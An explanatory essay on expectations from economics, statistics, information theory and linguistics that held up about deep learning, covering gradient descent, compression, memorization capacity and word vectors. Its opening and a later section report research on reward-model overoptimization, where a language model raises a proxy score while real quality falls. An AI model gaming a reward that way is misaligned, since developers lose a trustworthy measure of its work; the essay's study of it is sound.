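# Expectations borrowed from other fields that proved right about deep learning

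## What does it take for a borrowed expectation about neural networks to hold up?

Deep learning is the training of neural networks, computer programs whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of adjustable numbers. Many of the people who built and studied these networks came from fields such as economics, linguistics, statistics and physics, and some of the expectations they brought with them proved right. In the 1970s the British economist Charles Goodhart warned that a statistical regularity tends to break down once an authority tries to use it for control. Nearly fifty years later, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) trained language models to raise a score that stood in for quality. Quality at first rose with the score, then fell while the score kept rising.

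A familiar expectation from statistics held up less well. One textbook warns that a model with no errors on its training data "will typically generalize poorly", or do badly on new data. *Reconciling modern machine-learning practice and the classical bias–variance trade-off* (Belkin, Hsu and colleagues, 2019) quotes that line and shows models for which it fails. As these models grew past the point of a perfect fit, their error on new data came down again, typically below the lowest error that smaller models had reached. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) objects that simple linear models behave the same way and that older parts of learning theory explain it. On that view, the failure was limited to a popular rule of thumb and did not extend to statistics as a whole.

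Both expectations came from a respectable field and sounded sensible. To judge such cases, a reader needs to know roughly what happens when a network trains.

### How training works

A neural network is a mathematical function that turns one list of numbers into another. Hanada (2026), in *Deep Learning for Physicists*, uses the example of telling cats from dogs. A colour picture of 100 by 100 pixels is a list of 30,000 numbers, which the network has to turn into a 0 for a dog or a 1 for a cat. The network consists of layers of small units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers, called weights, adds the results, and passes the sum through a simple non-linear function to the next layer. "Deep" means that there are many layers. The weights start out random, and training adjusts them.

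Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, list the ingredients: an architecture (the layout of the layers), a dataset, an objective that measures how well or badly the network is doing, and a rule for changing the weights. Researchers usually state the objective as a loss, a number that training should make small. The rule is some version of gradient descent. For every weight, the computer works out how the loss would change if that weight rose slightly. It then moves all the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

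$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{old}} - \eta \, \nabla L(\theta_{\text{old}})$$

Here θ stands for the weights, L for the loss, ∇L for the list of slopes (the gradient) and η for the step size. Suppose a network has a single weight and its loss is (θ − 3)². At θ = 0 the loss is 9 and the slope is −6. With η = 0.1 the weight moves to 0.6, and the loss drops to 5.76. Training a large network repeats this step many times, usually on a small batch of examples at a time.

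A low training loss does not guarantee success, because a network could memorise the examples. Researchers therefore measure performance on a test set kept out of training.

The usual loss for predicting words or categories is cross-entropy, and a coin shows where it comes from. In Hanada's example someone tosses a coin 20 times and gets 17 heads. A fair coin would produce exactly 17 heads about 0.1% of the time. A coin that lands heads 85% of the time would do so about 24% of the time, and no other value does better. Statisticians call this choice, the value that makes the observed data most probable, the maximum likelihood estimate. Cross-entropy loss expresses the same idea as an average penalty. It is the average of minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what actually came next:

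$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log_2 p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

With logarithms in base 2, loss is measured in bits. On the record of 17 heads and 3 tails, a model that gives heads a probability of 50% has a loss of 1 bit per toss, and one that gives heads a probability of 85% has a loss of about 0.61 bits per toss.

A language model does the same with text. At each point, it gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary, where a token is a word or piece of a word. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) uses the phrase "The quick brown fox", after which the next token should be "jumps". If the vocabulary holds 32,000 tokens and the model gives them all the same probability, "jumps" takes about 15 bits to encode. It would take 1 bit if the model gave "jumps" a probability of one half.

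Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training a language model. The model learns to predict the next token in a large body of unlabeled text, much of it from the internet. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples or rewards. When the examples are good answers to copy, the objective is still to predict the next token, but on less text of higher quality.

Reinforcement learning trains a model, called the policy, by scoring its outputs and making high-scoring ones more likely, rather than by giving it answers to copy. When no program can check an answer, the score often comes from a reward model, a separate network trained on people's judgements of which of two answers is better. This score is a proxy, a measurable quantity that developers optimise in place of what they want. If reward were the only objective, the best policy would put all its probability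 on the single highest-scoring response. *Express Your Doubts* (2025) explains that developers therefore add a penalty for moving away from the pretrained model. A common measure of that distance is the KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they differ more.

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, improvements since January 2025 have come increasingly from techniques applied after pretraining and from extra computing power when the model is used, whereas earlier gains came mostly from larger models, more data and more computing power in pretraining. Expectations about rewards therefore matter more for current systems than for a language model that has only been pretrained.

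### Five tests

Anyone who knows the results can find an old idea that resembles them. Five questions make the comparison harder to pass:

- Did someone state the expectation before the result?
- Could it have failed?
- Did people with no stake in it check it?
- Does the reason given in the source field also operate in networks?
- Did it change what practitioners do?

Philosophers of science have long discussed the question of timing. In *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation over Prediction*, Dellsén (2025) says that a hypothesis predicts data if it fits them without having been designed to, and accommodates them if someone built it to fit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) recounts a thought experiment by the philosopher Patrick Maher that shows why this might matter. One person watches 99 tosses of a coin, recites the results and forecasts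 heads for the hundredth. Another calls all 100 tosses in advance and is right about the first 99. Most people would trust the second person's forecast for the hundredth toss more, since luck could hardly explain 99 correct calls.

Goodhart's warning came long before anyone trained a language model on a reward. A Reserve Bank of Australia bibliography places his papers in the volumes of a conference held in Sydney in July 1975. But a borrowed expectation must also be translated into a statement about neural networks, and the translator may already know how the experiments came out. Goodhart's warning doesn't specify a curve or a turning point. Gao and colleagues added both, and for one of their methods they did so before the test. In that method, a model writes many answers and the reward model picks the best. They settled on a formula after seeing data for up to 1,000 answers, then ran the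 experiment with up to 60,000.

Some philosophers have denied that it matters whether a hypothesis was stated before the evidence came in. John Stuart Mill thought that successful predictions impressed mainly the ignorant. John Maynard Keynes gave a better argument in 1921. He said that people who propose a hypothesis in advance usually have some independent reason for it, and that this reason supports the hypothesis no matter when it was proposed, so a lucky guess is no more credible for being early. Many philosophers now take a middle position, that stating a hypothesis early is a sign of some other merit, such as a reliable method behind it. If they are right, the date is useful evidence when the reasons for a hypothesis are obscure and adds much less once they are clear.

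The requirement that an expectation could have failed comes from Karl Popper, who held that confirmations should count only when they result from risky predictions. Deborah Mayo, a philosopher of statistics, calls a test severe to the extent that a false hypothesis would probably fail it. The claim that networks are shaped by their experience is not risky, because it is hard to imagine a result that would contradict it. The textbook claim about perfect fits turned out to be wrong, but it was good science in that it made a risky prediction.

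Severity also depends on how many candidates someone looked through. The Encyclopedia describes a study that compared a large number of infant experiences, such as weaning and toilet training, with later traits such as nail-biting. With so many pairs, some strong correlations were likely to turn up by chance. Someone who searches the maxims of a dozen disciplines for ones that suit deep learning is likely to find some by chance too, so a list of successes means little unless we know roughly how many maxims they considered.

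Independence is hard to judge. All three researchers who measured the economist's effect worked at OpenAI, which trains models on learned rewards. Their result was awkward for that method, so their motives are less of a concern than if the finding had been flattering. The experiment had a separate limitation, which was that a fixed network stood in for the human judges. Dellsén argues against the preference for early prediction by pointing out that data collected before a hypothesis existed cannot have been distorted to support it. An old experiment that a later author reads as support for a borrowed idea may therefore be fairly safe from that kind of distortion, even though the prediction did not come first.

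Whether a borrowed expectation holds up often depends on whether the reason behind it in the source field also operates in networks. The philosopher John Worrall offers a comparison from astronomy. Planets sometimes appear to move backwards across the sky. This follows directly from Copernicus's central idea, because a moving Earth periodically passes other planets. Ptolemy's astronomers could reproduce the motion only by adding and adjusting extra circles. Similarly, a borrowed expectation deserves more credit when the finding about networks follows from the source field's explanation with little adjustment of the analogy.

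In monetary policy, banks and borrowers can change their behaviour when an authority starts to steer by a number. With a reward model, the pressure comes instead from an optimisation procedure that finds high-scoring outputs, and *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives an explanation of the effect in terms of reinforcement learning. The similar outcomes do not settle whether the causes are alike. The textbook rule about large models rested on incomplete reasoning. Large models can fit noise, but Belkin and colleagues suggest that common training methods tend to favour smoother functions among those that fit, which the rule did not take into account.

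Few borrowed ideas do well when judged by their effect on practice. Simon and colleagues concede that people still train networks with methods found largely by trial and error, and that theory plays little role in daily work. Practitioners may also follow a textbook in one respect and depart from it in another. In 2019 Belkin and colleagues described a best practice of choosing networks large enough to fit the training data without error, contrary to textbook advice. They also noted that practitioners typically ended training once the estimated error on new data stopped improving, which is consistent with that advice. And a practice can agree with another field without having come from it. Developers who penalise distance from the pretrained model are doing what an economist might recommend, but they could have learned to do so by watching training runs go wrong. The best evidence of influence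 is a record of people saying that they changed their methods because of the borrowed idea.

### Four strengths of success

An expectation can hold up in different ways, and the differences affect how far anyone should rely on it in a new case.

- A theorem that applies directly: the source field proved a result, and networks meet its conditions.
- A shared mechanism: the cause that the source field identified is also at work in networks.
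- A matching regularity: the same pattern appears in networks, but its cause may differ.
- A useful caution: the idea tells researchers what to check, without forecasting what they will find.

The five questions matter more for some of these expectations than for others. For a theorem, timing hardly matters, and the main task is to check that its conditions hold. Early and risky forecasts matter far more for a matching regularity, because without a known cause, little else supports it outside the measured range. A caution may change practice more than any of the others and still be too vague to be proved wrong.

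### Fields that helped to build the networks

Several of the fields that turned out to be right about deep learning had helped to invent it. Simon and colleagues trace the theory of deep learning to the McCulloch–Pitts neuron, a mathematical model of a nerve cell by a neurophysiologist and a logician, and to the perceptron, an early learning machine by the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt. They also describe a tradition in statistical physics that developed theories of simple learning machines alongside those from statistics. Maximum likelihood came from statistics, where Ronald Fisher popularised it. Reinforcement learning took its name from psychologists' work on animals.

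Agreement between these fields and the behaviour of networks is therefore not fully independent evidence. If engineers train a model to minimise a quantity taken from information theory, information theory will naturally describe what the model minimises. However, designers choose the loss, the architecture and the update rule, but not what the units in the middle layers come to respond to, or how the error falls as the model grows. A correct forecast about those outcomes counts for more, even when it comes from a field that supplied some of the parts. Monetary economics had no part in the design of gradient descent, so the economist's success does not raise this difficulty.

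## Is predicting text the same as compressing it, as information theory says?

The loss that language models minimise comes from information theory, which Claude Shannon founded in 1948 with a theory of how to send messages efficiently. His theory implies that anyone who can predict a message well can also compress it, and vice versa.

A language model's total loss on a text is the size of the compressed file the model could make of it. This follows from the mathematics, so no experiment could have refuted it. A further expectation is that a model that compresses text better will also be more capable at other tasks. That could have turned out false, and the evidence for it is good but incomplete.

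### From probabilities to file sizes

Lossless compression rewrites data in fewer bits so that a receiver can recover the original exactly. It gives short codes to common symbols and long codes to rare ones. Suppose a text uses four symbols with probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. Codes of equal length take 2 bits per symbol, while the codes 0, 10, 110 and 111 take an average of 1.75 bits.

Short codes are scarce. Once one symbol has the code 0, no other code may begin with 0, or the receiver could not tell where a symbol ends. A one-bit code therefore uses up half of the available room, a two-bit code a quarter, and a code of ℓ bits a share of 2<sup>−ℓ</sup>. The shares cannot add up to more than 1. The average length is lowest when each symbol's share equals its probability p, which means a code of −log₂ p bits. The average of these ideal lengths is the entropy:

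$$H(p) = -\sum_x p(x)\log_2 p(x)$$

Shannon's source coding theorem states that no lossless code can have an average length below the entropy.

A language model gives out new probabilities at every step, but the cost of each symbol follows the same rule. If three symbols arrive in turn, and the model had given them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, they cost 1 + 2 + 3 = 6 bits. Most probabilities are less tidy, and a separate code for each symbol cannot contain a fraction of a bit. Arithmetic coding, which Jorma Rissanen and Richard Pasco developed in the 1970s, solves this by turning the whole message into a single number between 0 and 1:

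1. Divide the interval from 0 to 1 among the possible first symbols, in proportion to their probabilities.
2. Keep the piece that belongs to the symbol that actually came, and divide it in the same way for the next symbol.
3. After the last symbol, send just enough binary digits to pick out a range inside the final piece.

In the example, suppose the first symbol corresponds to the lower half of the interval, the second to the second quarter of that half, from 1/8 to 1/4, and the third to the first eighth of that quarter, from 1/8 to 9/64. The final piece is 1/64 wide, and the six binary digits 001000 identify it. The receiver runs the same model, sees that the number lies in the lower half, writes down the first symbol, and decodes the rest in the same way.

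When the probabilities don't give a whole number of bits, rounding adds less than two bits to the whole message, however long it is. In *Language Modeling Is Compression*, Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023) encode the four letters "AIXI" using a made-up model. The final interval is 0.019 wide, which corresponds to an ideal length of 5.7 bits. The actual code takes 7 bits, compared with 32 for plain text.

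The file size is therefore within two bits of the sum of the bits needed for each symbol. Cross-entropy loss is the average of those same bit counts, so a text of T symbols with a loss of L takes about T × L bits. Hanada's 20 coin tosses take 20 bits under the fair-coin model and about 12.2 bits under the model that gives heads a probability of 85%. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) points out that compression therefore depends almost entirely on the quality of the model's predictions.

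If the true probabilities are p and the model's are q, the average cost per symbol splits into two parts:

$$H(p,q) = H(p) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q)$$

A model's average loss, in bits, is the entropy of the source plus the KL divergence. No model can get below the entropy, so training can reduce only the KL divergence, which here is the number of bits wasted by wrong predictions. If a coin lands heads 85% of the time, a model that treats it as fair uses 1 bit per flip. Of that, 0.61 bits come from the coin's own randomness and 0.39 are wasted.

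Conversely, any lossless compressor implicitly defines a probability model, as *Synchronizing Probabilities in Model-Driven Lossless Compression* (2026) explains. If the program gzip produces a shorter file when the next letter is "e" than when it is "q", it has in effect given "e" the higher probability. Delétang and colleagues used this to make gzip continue a Wikipedia passage about the House of Lords. The output was gibberish, while Chinchilla, a language model from DeepMind, continued the same passage in sensible English. Both programs are predictors in the mathematical sense, but Chinchilla is a far better one.

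### How predictable is English?

In Shannon's 1951 paper *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English*, a person guessed an unfamiliar passage one character at a time and learned the right answer after each guess. In one run, the person got 89 of 129 characters right. Shannon noted that a receiver could restore the passage from a shortened text containing only the misses, if the receiver had an "identical twin" of the person who would make the same guesses. The receiver's copy of the model does the twin's job in arithmetic coding.

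Shannon estimated the entropy of English by having a subject guess each character until they got it right, and counting the guesses. The samples came from a biography of Thomas Jefferson and used an alphabet of 26 letters and a space. Someone who knew nothing about English would need about 4.75 bits to encode each character, and someone who knew only how common each letter is would need 4.03. When the subject could see about 100 preceding characters, their first guess was right 80 times out of 100. Shannon calculated from the counts that the entropy was between 0.6 and 1.3 bits per character.

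He cautioned that this range came from small samples and that he had proved the lower bound only for an ideal predictor, although rough calculations suggested that it held for people too. The range also depended on the type of text, since newspapers, scientific writing and poetry were generally harder to guess.

Counting guesses has another weakness, because a confident first guess and a hesitant one count the same. Cover and King (1978), in *A Convergent Gambling Estimate of the Entropy of English*, showed that Shannon's bounds would not close in on the true value even with unlimited data, except in special cases. They asked people to bet on the next character instead, at odds of 27 for 1. A person who stakes a fraction b of their capital on the character that comes sees the capital multiply by 27b. If someone starts with a capital of 1 and has S<sub>n</sub> after n bets, Cover and King's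 estimate is the left-hand side of this equation, and writing S<sub>n</sub> as a product of the stakes gives the right-hand side:

$$\left(1 - \frac{1}{n}\log_{27} S_n\right)\log_2 27 = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\log_2 b_t$$

The right-hand side is the cross-entropy loss, with stakes in place of probabilities. Cover and King scored people on the same quantity that developers now use to train language models.

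Shannon suggested that English might prove even more predictable once structure across paragraphs and chapters was taken into account. This was a claim about English that could have been wrong, unlike the mathematical identity between prediction and compression. *Large language models and the entropy of English* (2025) uses language models to revisit the question and reports small but significant dependencies between characters that are far apart. As the context grows, the models also predict a larger share of characters with near certainty.

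### Large models as compressors

Delétang and colleagues, nearly all at Google DeepMind, tested how well language models compress a gigabyte each of Wikipedia text, greyscale image patches from ImageNet and recorded speech from LibriSpeech. They cut the data into 2,048-byte pieces and coded each piece separately with arithmetic coding, without training the large models any further. They compared the models with general-purpose programs such as gzip and with two specialised formats, PNG for images and FLAC for sound.

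According to the paper's abstract, Chinchilla 70B, which has 70 billion parameters (weights), compressed the image patches to 43.4% of their raw size, against 58.5% for PNG, and the speech to 16.4%, against 30.3% for FLAC. The paper's results table lists 48.0% for the images and 21.0% for the speech, which are still smaller than PNG and FLAC achieved.

Chinchilla's developers trained it on text, although Delétang and colleagues concede that some websites might have included a few images or sounds encoded as text. They attribute its generalisation to other kinds of data to in-context learning, in which a large model picks up the pattern of a sequence from its earlier part without changing its weights. A small network with 3.2 million parameters, which they trained only on Wikipedia, did not generalise in this way. It cut Wikipedia text to 17% of its size but more than doubled the size of the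 images and the speech. No lossless compressor can shrink everything, because there are fewer short files than long ones. On random data, Meta's Llama 2 produced files about 3% longer than the originals.

PNG is a fairly weak baseline. In *Large Language Model for Lossless Image Compression with Visual Prompts* (2025), it needed 4.23 bits per colour value on one set of high-resolution photographs, while the newer JPEG-XL format needed 2.79. The paper also describes an image compressor built around a language model, whose files were 12.3% to 17.9% smaller than JPEG-XL's on high-resolution collections. A system built on a language model can therefore beat a stronger specialised format too, at least when it is designed for images. The model doesn't always have to be huge. *OmniZip* (2026) describes small networks for several kinds of data that improve on the audio format FLAC by 15% to 23% on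 LibriSpeech, a set of speech recordings.

All these comparisons leave out the size of the model, which the receiver also needs. At two bytes per parameter, Chinchilla 70B takes up 140 gigabytes, while each test set was one gigabyte. When Delétang and colleagues included the model, the images came to 14,048% of their original size and the speech to 14,021%. They estimated that a model of this kind would need terabytes of data before it saved any space. In tests with smaller networks, they found that for each amount of data, enlarging the model beyond a certain size increased the total. Scaling laws, the fitted formulas that relate loss to model size, don't count the model as part of the compressed data.

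According to *Information Compression in the AI Era* (2024), researchers disagree about whether a compressed file's size should include the network's parameters. A compressor called NNCP avoids the dispute because the sender and receiver start with identical untrained networks and train them on the text as it is sent, so only the training program has to accompany the file. *An Introduction to Compression-Based Machine Learning* (2026) places variants of NNCP and of another program, CMIX, in the top two positions of the Large Text Compression Benchmark. *OmniZip* reports 0.85 bits per byte for NNCP on a billion bytes of Wikipedia, while gzip and similar programs need about 2.3. Neural prediction can therefore compress text better than these programs even when the model is counted.

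### How many bits fit in a parameter?

Because loss measures compressed file size, researchers can use it to measure how much a network has stored. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained small language models on random sequences of 64 tokens. The vocabulary had 2,048 tokens, so each token carried exactly 11 bits and each sequence 704. Random data contains no patterns to learn, so a model can lower its loss only by memorising. After training, the researchers calculated how many bits it would take to encode the data using the model. The reduction from the original size was the amount the model had memorised.

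In models of 100,000 to 20 million parameters, the amount of data memorized rose with more training data, then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Storing each parameter in 32 bits instead of 16 raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits, so most of the extra precision was not used for memorization. These capacity figures are lower bounds, since gradient descent may not find the most efficient way to store the data.

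The figure depends heavily on the task and the training:

- *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (2026) cites an earlier estimate by Allen-Zhu and Li of 2 bits per parameter when a model saw each fact 1,000 times, and 1 bit when it saw each fact 100 times.
- *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) adapted the method of Morris and colleagues to the memorising of random labels and found about 0.78 bits.
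- *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) combines the earlier results into a range of 2 to 4 bits.

Morris and colleagues also trained models on real text, where learning general patterns improves prediction. The models memorised individual passages until they reached capacity. Error on new text rose as the amount of data approached that capacity, then dropped quickly once the data exceeded it. This drop resembles the second fall in error that Belkin and colleagues described. One theory, which Morris and colleagues propose but had not tested separately, is that a model without room for every example has to store what the examples share.

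"How much do language models memorize?" estimates that GPT-style models can memorise about 3.6 bits per parameter. If that holds for much larger models, one with 8 billion parameters could memorise about 3.6 gigabytes. The paper mentions a model of that size trained on about 7 terabytes of text, roughly 2,000 times as much.

### Does better compression bring general ability?

The bet goes back to Ray Solomonoff, who in 1964 described an ideal predictor that combines every predictor a computer could run. Each one gets a weight of 2<sup>−ℓ</sup>, where ℓ is the length of its program in bits, so that simpler programs count for more. If S is the combination and q is any single predictor in it, then S(x) is at least 2<sup>−ℓ(q)</sup> q(x) for any data x. Taking logarithms gives:

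$$-\log_2 S(x) \le -\log_2 q(x) + \ell(q)$$

If a 1,000-bit program predicts the data very well, Solomonoff's predictor needs at most 1,000 bits more than that program to encode the data, however long the data is. It therefore finds any regularity that a short program can express. But no computer can carry out the full calculation, and the theorem does not extend to networks trained by gradient descent on web pages.

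Others turned the ideal into practical tests. *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* (2026) traces the idea through Matthew Mahoney, who proposed text compression as a test of machine intelligence in 1999, and Marcus Hutter, who launched a prize for compressing Wikipedia in 2006. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Generalization and Robustness via Data Compression* (2024) names Jack Rae and Ilya Sutskever among later supporters. Both argued in 2023 that compression helps to explain why models generalise. The reasoning is that a program predicting the next line of a proof will do better if it can work out what follows from the earlier lines. Mahoney and Hutter linked compression to intelligence well before modern language models existed, so their expectation counts as a prediction made in advance.

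The Delétang paper, which Hutter co-wrote, shows that large models compress well but does not compare compression with ability. Huang, Zhang and colleagues at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology and Tencent made that comparison in *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024). They measured how many bits per character 31 public models needed for web pages, computer code and mathematics papers recent enough that the models were unlikely to have trained on them. They then compared these results with the models' average scores on 12 benchmarks of knowledge, coding and mathematics. Models that needed fewer bits tended to score higher, with a correlation of −0.93, where −1 would be a perfect straight line. A model's average score typically lay about 3 percentage points from the line. The result is more convincing than a pattern within one family of models because these models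 came from different developers and varied in design.

The correlation between compression and benchmark scores was much looser when the text did not match the task, for instance when the researchers compared mathematics scores with the compression of ordinary web pages. They left Alibaba's Qwen models out of the mathematics calculation because those models appeared to have been trained on benchmark questions. That was reasonable, but it removed points that lay off the trend line. Computing power may also be a common cause, since a developer with more of it can train a larger model on more text, which is likely to improve both compression and scores. The correlation therefore cannot show that better compression produced the higher scores.

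A better test compares models with the same loss. *Towards Optimal Learning of Language Models* (2024) cites earlier work in which larger models tended to outperform smaller ones even when their final losses were equal. This would not happen if final loss determined ability. The paper suggests that the link between compression and ability could still hold if models are judged by their loss over the whole course of training. That total corresponds to the file size in NNCP-style compression, where a network that learns faster saves more bits even if it ends at the same loss. The suggestion is plausible, but here it accounts for a result that researchers already knew. It also replaces the measure that Huang and colleagues used.

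Two models with the same loss can differ in skill. Suppose that one symbol in a long proof decides whether the answer is right. A model that raises its probability for that symbol from 50% to 99% saves just under one bit. Another model could save as much by predicting the author's punctuation slightly better. *Why We Care About Understanding* (2026), a philosophical paper, similarly calls compression "promiscuous" because a program can shorten the same data by exploiting very different structures in it. A small compressed file is evidence that the model has found some regularities, but it doesn't show which ones.

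Huang and colleagues recommend evaluating models by how well they compress fresh text, because this is harder to prepare for than a fixed set of questions. *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* cites work that uses compression to select training data. Both uses concern pretraining. Huang and colleagues excluded fine-tuned models because training on questions and answers makes a model worse at predicting arbitrary text. A fine-tuned model may therefore solve more problems than its pretrained version but compress web pages less well. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* attributes recent improvements increasingly to techniques applied after pretraining, so loss on ordinary text probably misses a growing share of the differences in capability between current models.

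## How much can be learned from the contexts of words, as distributional linguists claimed?

Some of the regularities that language models find in text concern which words appear near each other. In the 1950s, some linguists proposed that the contexts a word appears in carry a good deal of information about its meaning. Linguists now call this idea the distributional hypothesis.

The distributional linguists' claim that a word's contexts correlate with its meaning has held up very well. Programs that process only text can recover synonyms, rough maps and the cycle of the months. Whether a word's contexts make up its meaning is harder to settle, partly because people disagree about what meaning is.

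### What Harris and Firth claimed

The American linguist Zellig Harris wanted to describe languages without relying on history or meaning. In *Distributional Structure*, Harris (1954) defined a word's distribution as the sum of all the environments in which it occurs. He expected that "difference of meaning correlates with difference of distribution".

Harris's example was "oculist" and "eye-doctor". As a linguist collects more text, the two words turn up in almost the same environments, apart from sentences that contain both, such as one explaining that "oculist" is the fancier name. "Lawyer" shares some of these environments but rarely appears in sentences about eye examinations. Linking meaning to distribution in this way was a risky claim at the time. Even Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, who suggested the pair to Harris, thought that nobody could establish such a link.

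Harris denied that vocabulary corresponds one to one with any independent classification of meanings, and said that linguists could not fully define a word's meaning from the words around it.

The British linguist J. R. Firth wrote in 1957, "You shall know a word by the company it keeps". *What company do words keep?* (Brunila and LaViolette, 2022) explains that Firth was describing only one "mode of meaning" among several. A full account also needed the "context of situation", which included the speakers, what they were doing, the objects around them and the effect of their words. One of his students studied buying and selling at markets in what is now Libya, and considered the traders' activities, attitudes and backgrounds as well as their language. Models trained only on text are closer to Harris's programme, although people usually quote Firth.

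*Distributional semantics in linguistic and cognitive research* (Lenci, 2008) separates a weak and a strong version of the distributional hypothesis. In the weak version, a word's meaning influences where it occurs, so its contexts are evidence about its meaning. In the strong version, meeting a word in many contexts helps to form a person's mental representation of its meaning. Some philosophers go further and hold that a word's meaning consists in its relations to other words. Harris's claim was close to the weak version, since he offered a method for linguists and made no claim about how minds work.

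A network trained only on text must learn whatever it learns about words from their contexts, because it has no other input. This does not show that people learn in the same way, but experiments on networks can measure how much a learner could get from contexts alone.

### From counts to word vectors

The simplest distributional model is a table of counts. Grindrod, Porter and Hansen (2024) give a small invented example in *Distributional Semantics, Holism, and the Instability of Meaning*, showing how often three animal words occur near three other words. The numbers in brackets are calculated from their counts and are explained below.

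| | paws | bark | wing |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 50 (−0.08) | 77 (0.65) | 3 (−3.22) |
| cat | 48 (1.13) | 4 (−2.35) | 2 (−2.54) |
| bird | 0 (−∞) | 10 (−1.11) | 47 (1.93) |

Each row of counts is a vector, or list of numbers. A common way to compare two vectors is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. Even with only three columns, the cosine is higher for "dog" and "cat" (0.61) than for "dog" and "bird" (0.21) or "cat" and "bird" (0.06).

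Raw counts give a lot of weight to words that are simply common. Pointwise mutual information (PMI) corrects for this by comparing each count with what chance would produce:

$$\mathrm{PMI}(w,c) = \log_2 \frac{\#(w,c)\,N}{\#(w)\,\#(c)}$$

Here #(w,c) is the number of times that word w occurs with context word c, #(w) and #(c) are their totals, and N is the total for the whole table. "Cat" has a total of 54, "paws" has 98, and N is 241, so they would be expected to occur together about 22 times by chance. They occur together 48 times, which gives a PMI of 1.13. "Dog" occurs with "paws" slightly more often, 50 times, but the number expected by chance is about 53, so the PMI is just below zero.

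Pairs that never occur together have a PMI of minus infinity, so researchers often replace all negative values with zero. In this table, "dog" and "cat" would then have nothing in common, because "dog" would have a positive value only for "bark" and "cat" only for "paws". Real tables have thousands of columns, and both words would have positive values for some of them, such as "fur" and "vet".

In 2013, researchers at Google led by Tomas Mikolov released word2vec, a program that learns word vectors without building a table. It gives every word, and every context word, a vector of perhaps a few hundred numbers. Training adjusts the vectors so that the program can distinguish real pairs, which occurred near each other in text, from pairs it has put together at random. For each pair, the program multiplies the matching entries of the two vectors and adds the results to get their dot product,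 which it converts into a probability that the pair is real.

Levy and Goldberg, in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization*, worked out in 2014 what this training aims for. Suppose that the program makes k random pairs for every real one. A particular pair then appears #(w,c) times as a real pair and about k × #(w) × #(c) / N times as a random one. The best probability for the program to give is the share of appearances that are real. With k = 1, "cat" and "paws" appear 48 times as a real pair and about 22 times as a random one, so the best answer is about 69%. The program converts a dot product x into a probability with the formula 1/(1 + e<sup>−x</sup>). Solving for x gives:

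$$\vec{w}\cdot\vec{c} = \mathrm{PMI}(w,c) - \log k$$

with natural logarithms in place of base 2. The ideal vectors therefore reproduce the PMI table, shifted by a constant. Mathematicians call it factorising a table when they write it as the product of two smaller ones, and word2vec does so without ever computing the original.

The result is exact only if the vectors are long enough for training to set every dot product independently. Levy and Goldberg's tests on Wikipedia used a vocabulary of 189,533 words, far too many for vectors of a few hundred dimensions to meet that condition. Word2vec therefore had to approximate, and its training gave priority to frequent pairs. Vectors made by factorising the table directly did at least as well on word similarity but worse on analogies, and Levy and Goldberg suspected that word2vec's priority for frequent pairs explained the difference.

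For word2vec, at least, this is close to a theorem that applies directly. Computational linguists already used PMI to measure association, and word2vec's training target turned out to be the same quantity. But the theorem does not establish that the table captures meaning, which is what Harris's hypothesis is about. Harris also may not have guided the people who built these systems. According to Brunila and LaViolette, the papers on word vectors in the 1990s generally cited neither him nor Firth, and researchers cited Harris frequently only after word2vec appeared.

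### Synonyms, cities and analogies

In 1997, the psychologists Thomas Landauer and Susan Dumais tested whether a method called latent semantic analysis could identify synonyms. The method counts how often each word appears in each passage, then compresses the table of counts, giving each word a vector of a few hundred numbers. Two words can have similar vectors even if they never appear in the same passage. After processing an encyclopedia, the method scored 64.4% on 80 multiple-choice synonym questions from a test of English for foreign students. Applicants to American colleges from non-English-speaking countries averaged 64.5% on the same questions.

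Word vectors can fail to separate different kinds of relatedness. *The distributional hypothesis* (Sahlgren, 2008) distinguishes words that occur together, such as "hungry" and "wolf", from words that can replace each other, such as "hungry" and "thirsty". Opposites often replace each other as easily as synonyms do, and simple models cannot separate the two. The essay *What Large Language Models Know* (2024) describes a set of vectors in which the closest words to "queen" include "princess" and "king", but also "coronation" and "crown".

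Lenci reports that early models also had trouble with the parts of objects and their typical colours, such as the yellow of a banana. A likely reason is that writers seldom mention what their readers already know.

Text contains a surprising amount of information about geography. In 2009, Max Louwerse and Rolf Zwaan used latent semantic analysis to compare the contexts in which the names of the 50 largest US cities appeared in newspaper articles. They placed the cities on a plane so that those with similar contexts were close together, and the positions correlated with the cities' real longitudes and latitudes. Simply counting which cities appeared together gave a similar result.

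Word2vec became famous for analogies such as subtracting the vector for "man" from "king" and adding "woman", which gives a vector close to "queen". *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (2025) explains this with a model in which each word is a set of yes-or-no attributes, such as royal or male, that determine how often words occur together. If each attribute multiplies the chance of two words occurring together by its own factor, taking logarithms turns the product of these factors into a sum. "King" then becomes roughly "royal" plus "male", and replacing "male" with "female" gives "queen". This would also explain why analogies work better with the logarithm of the association between words than with the association itself.

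The pattern persists even after researchers remove every instance where the paired words in an analogy, such as "king" and "queen", occur together in the text. It must therefore come from other context words that royal or female terms share. The usual analogy test is lenient, though, because it excludes the three words in the question from the possible answers. Tal Linzen showed in 2016 that the closest vector is often one of those three.

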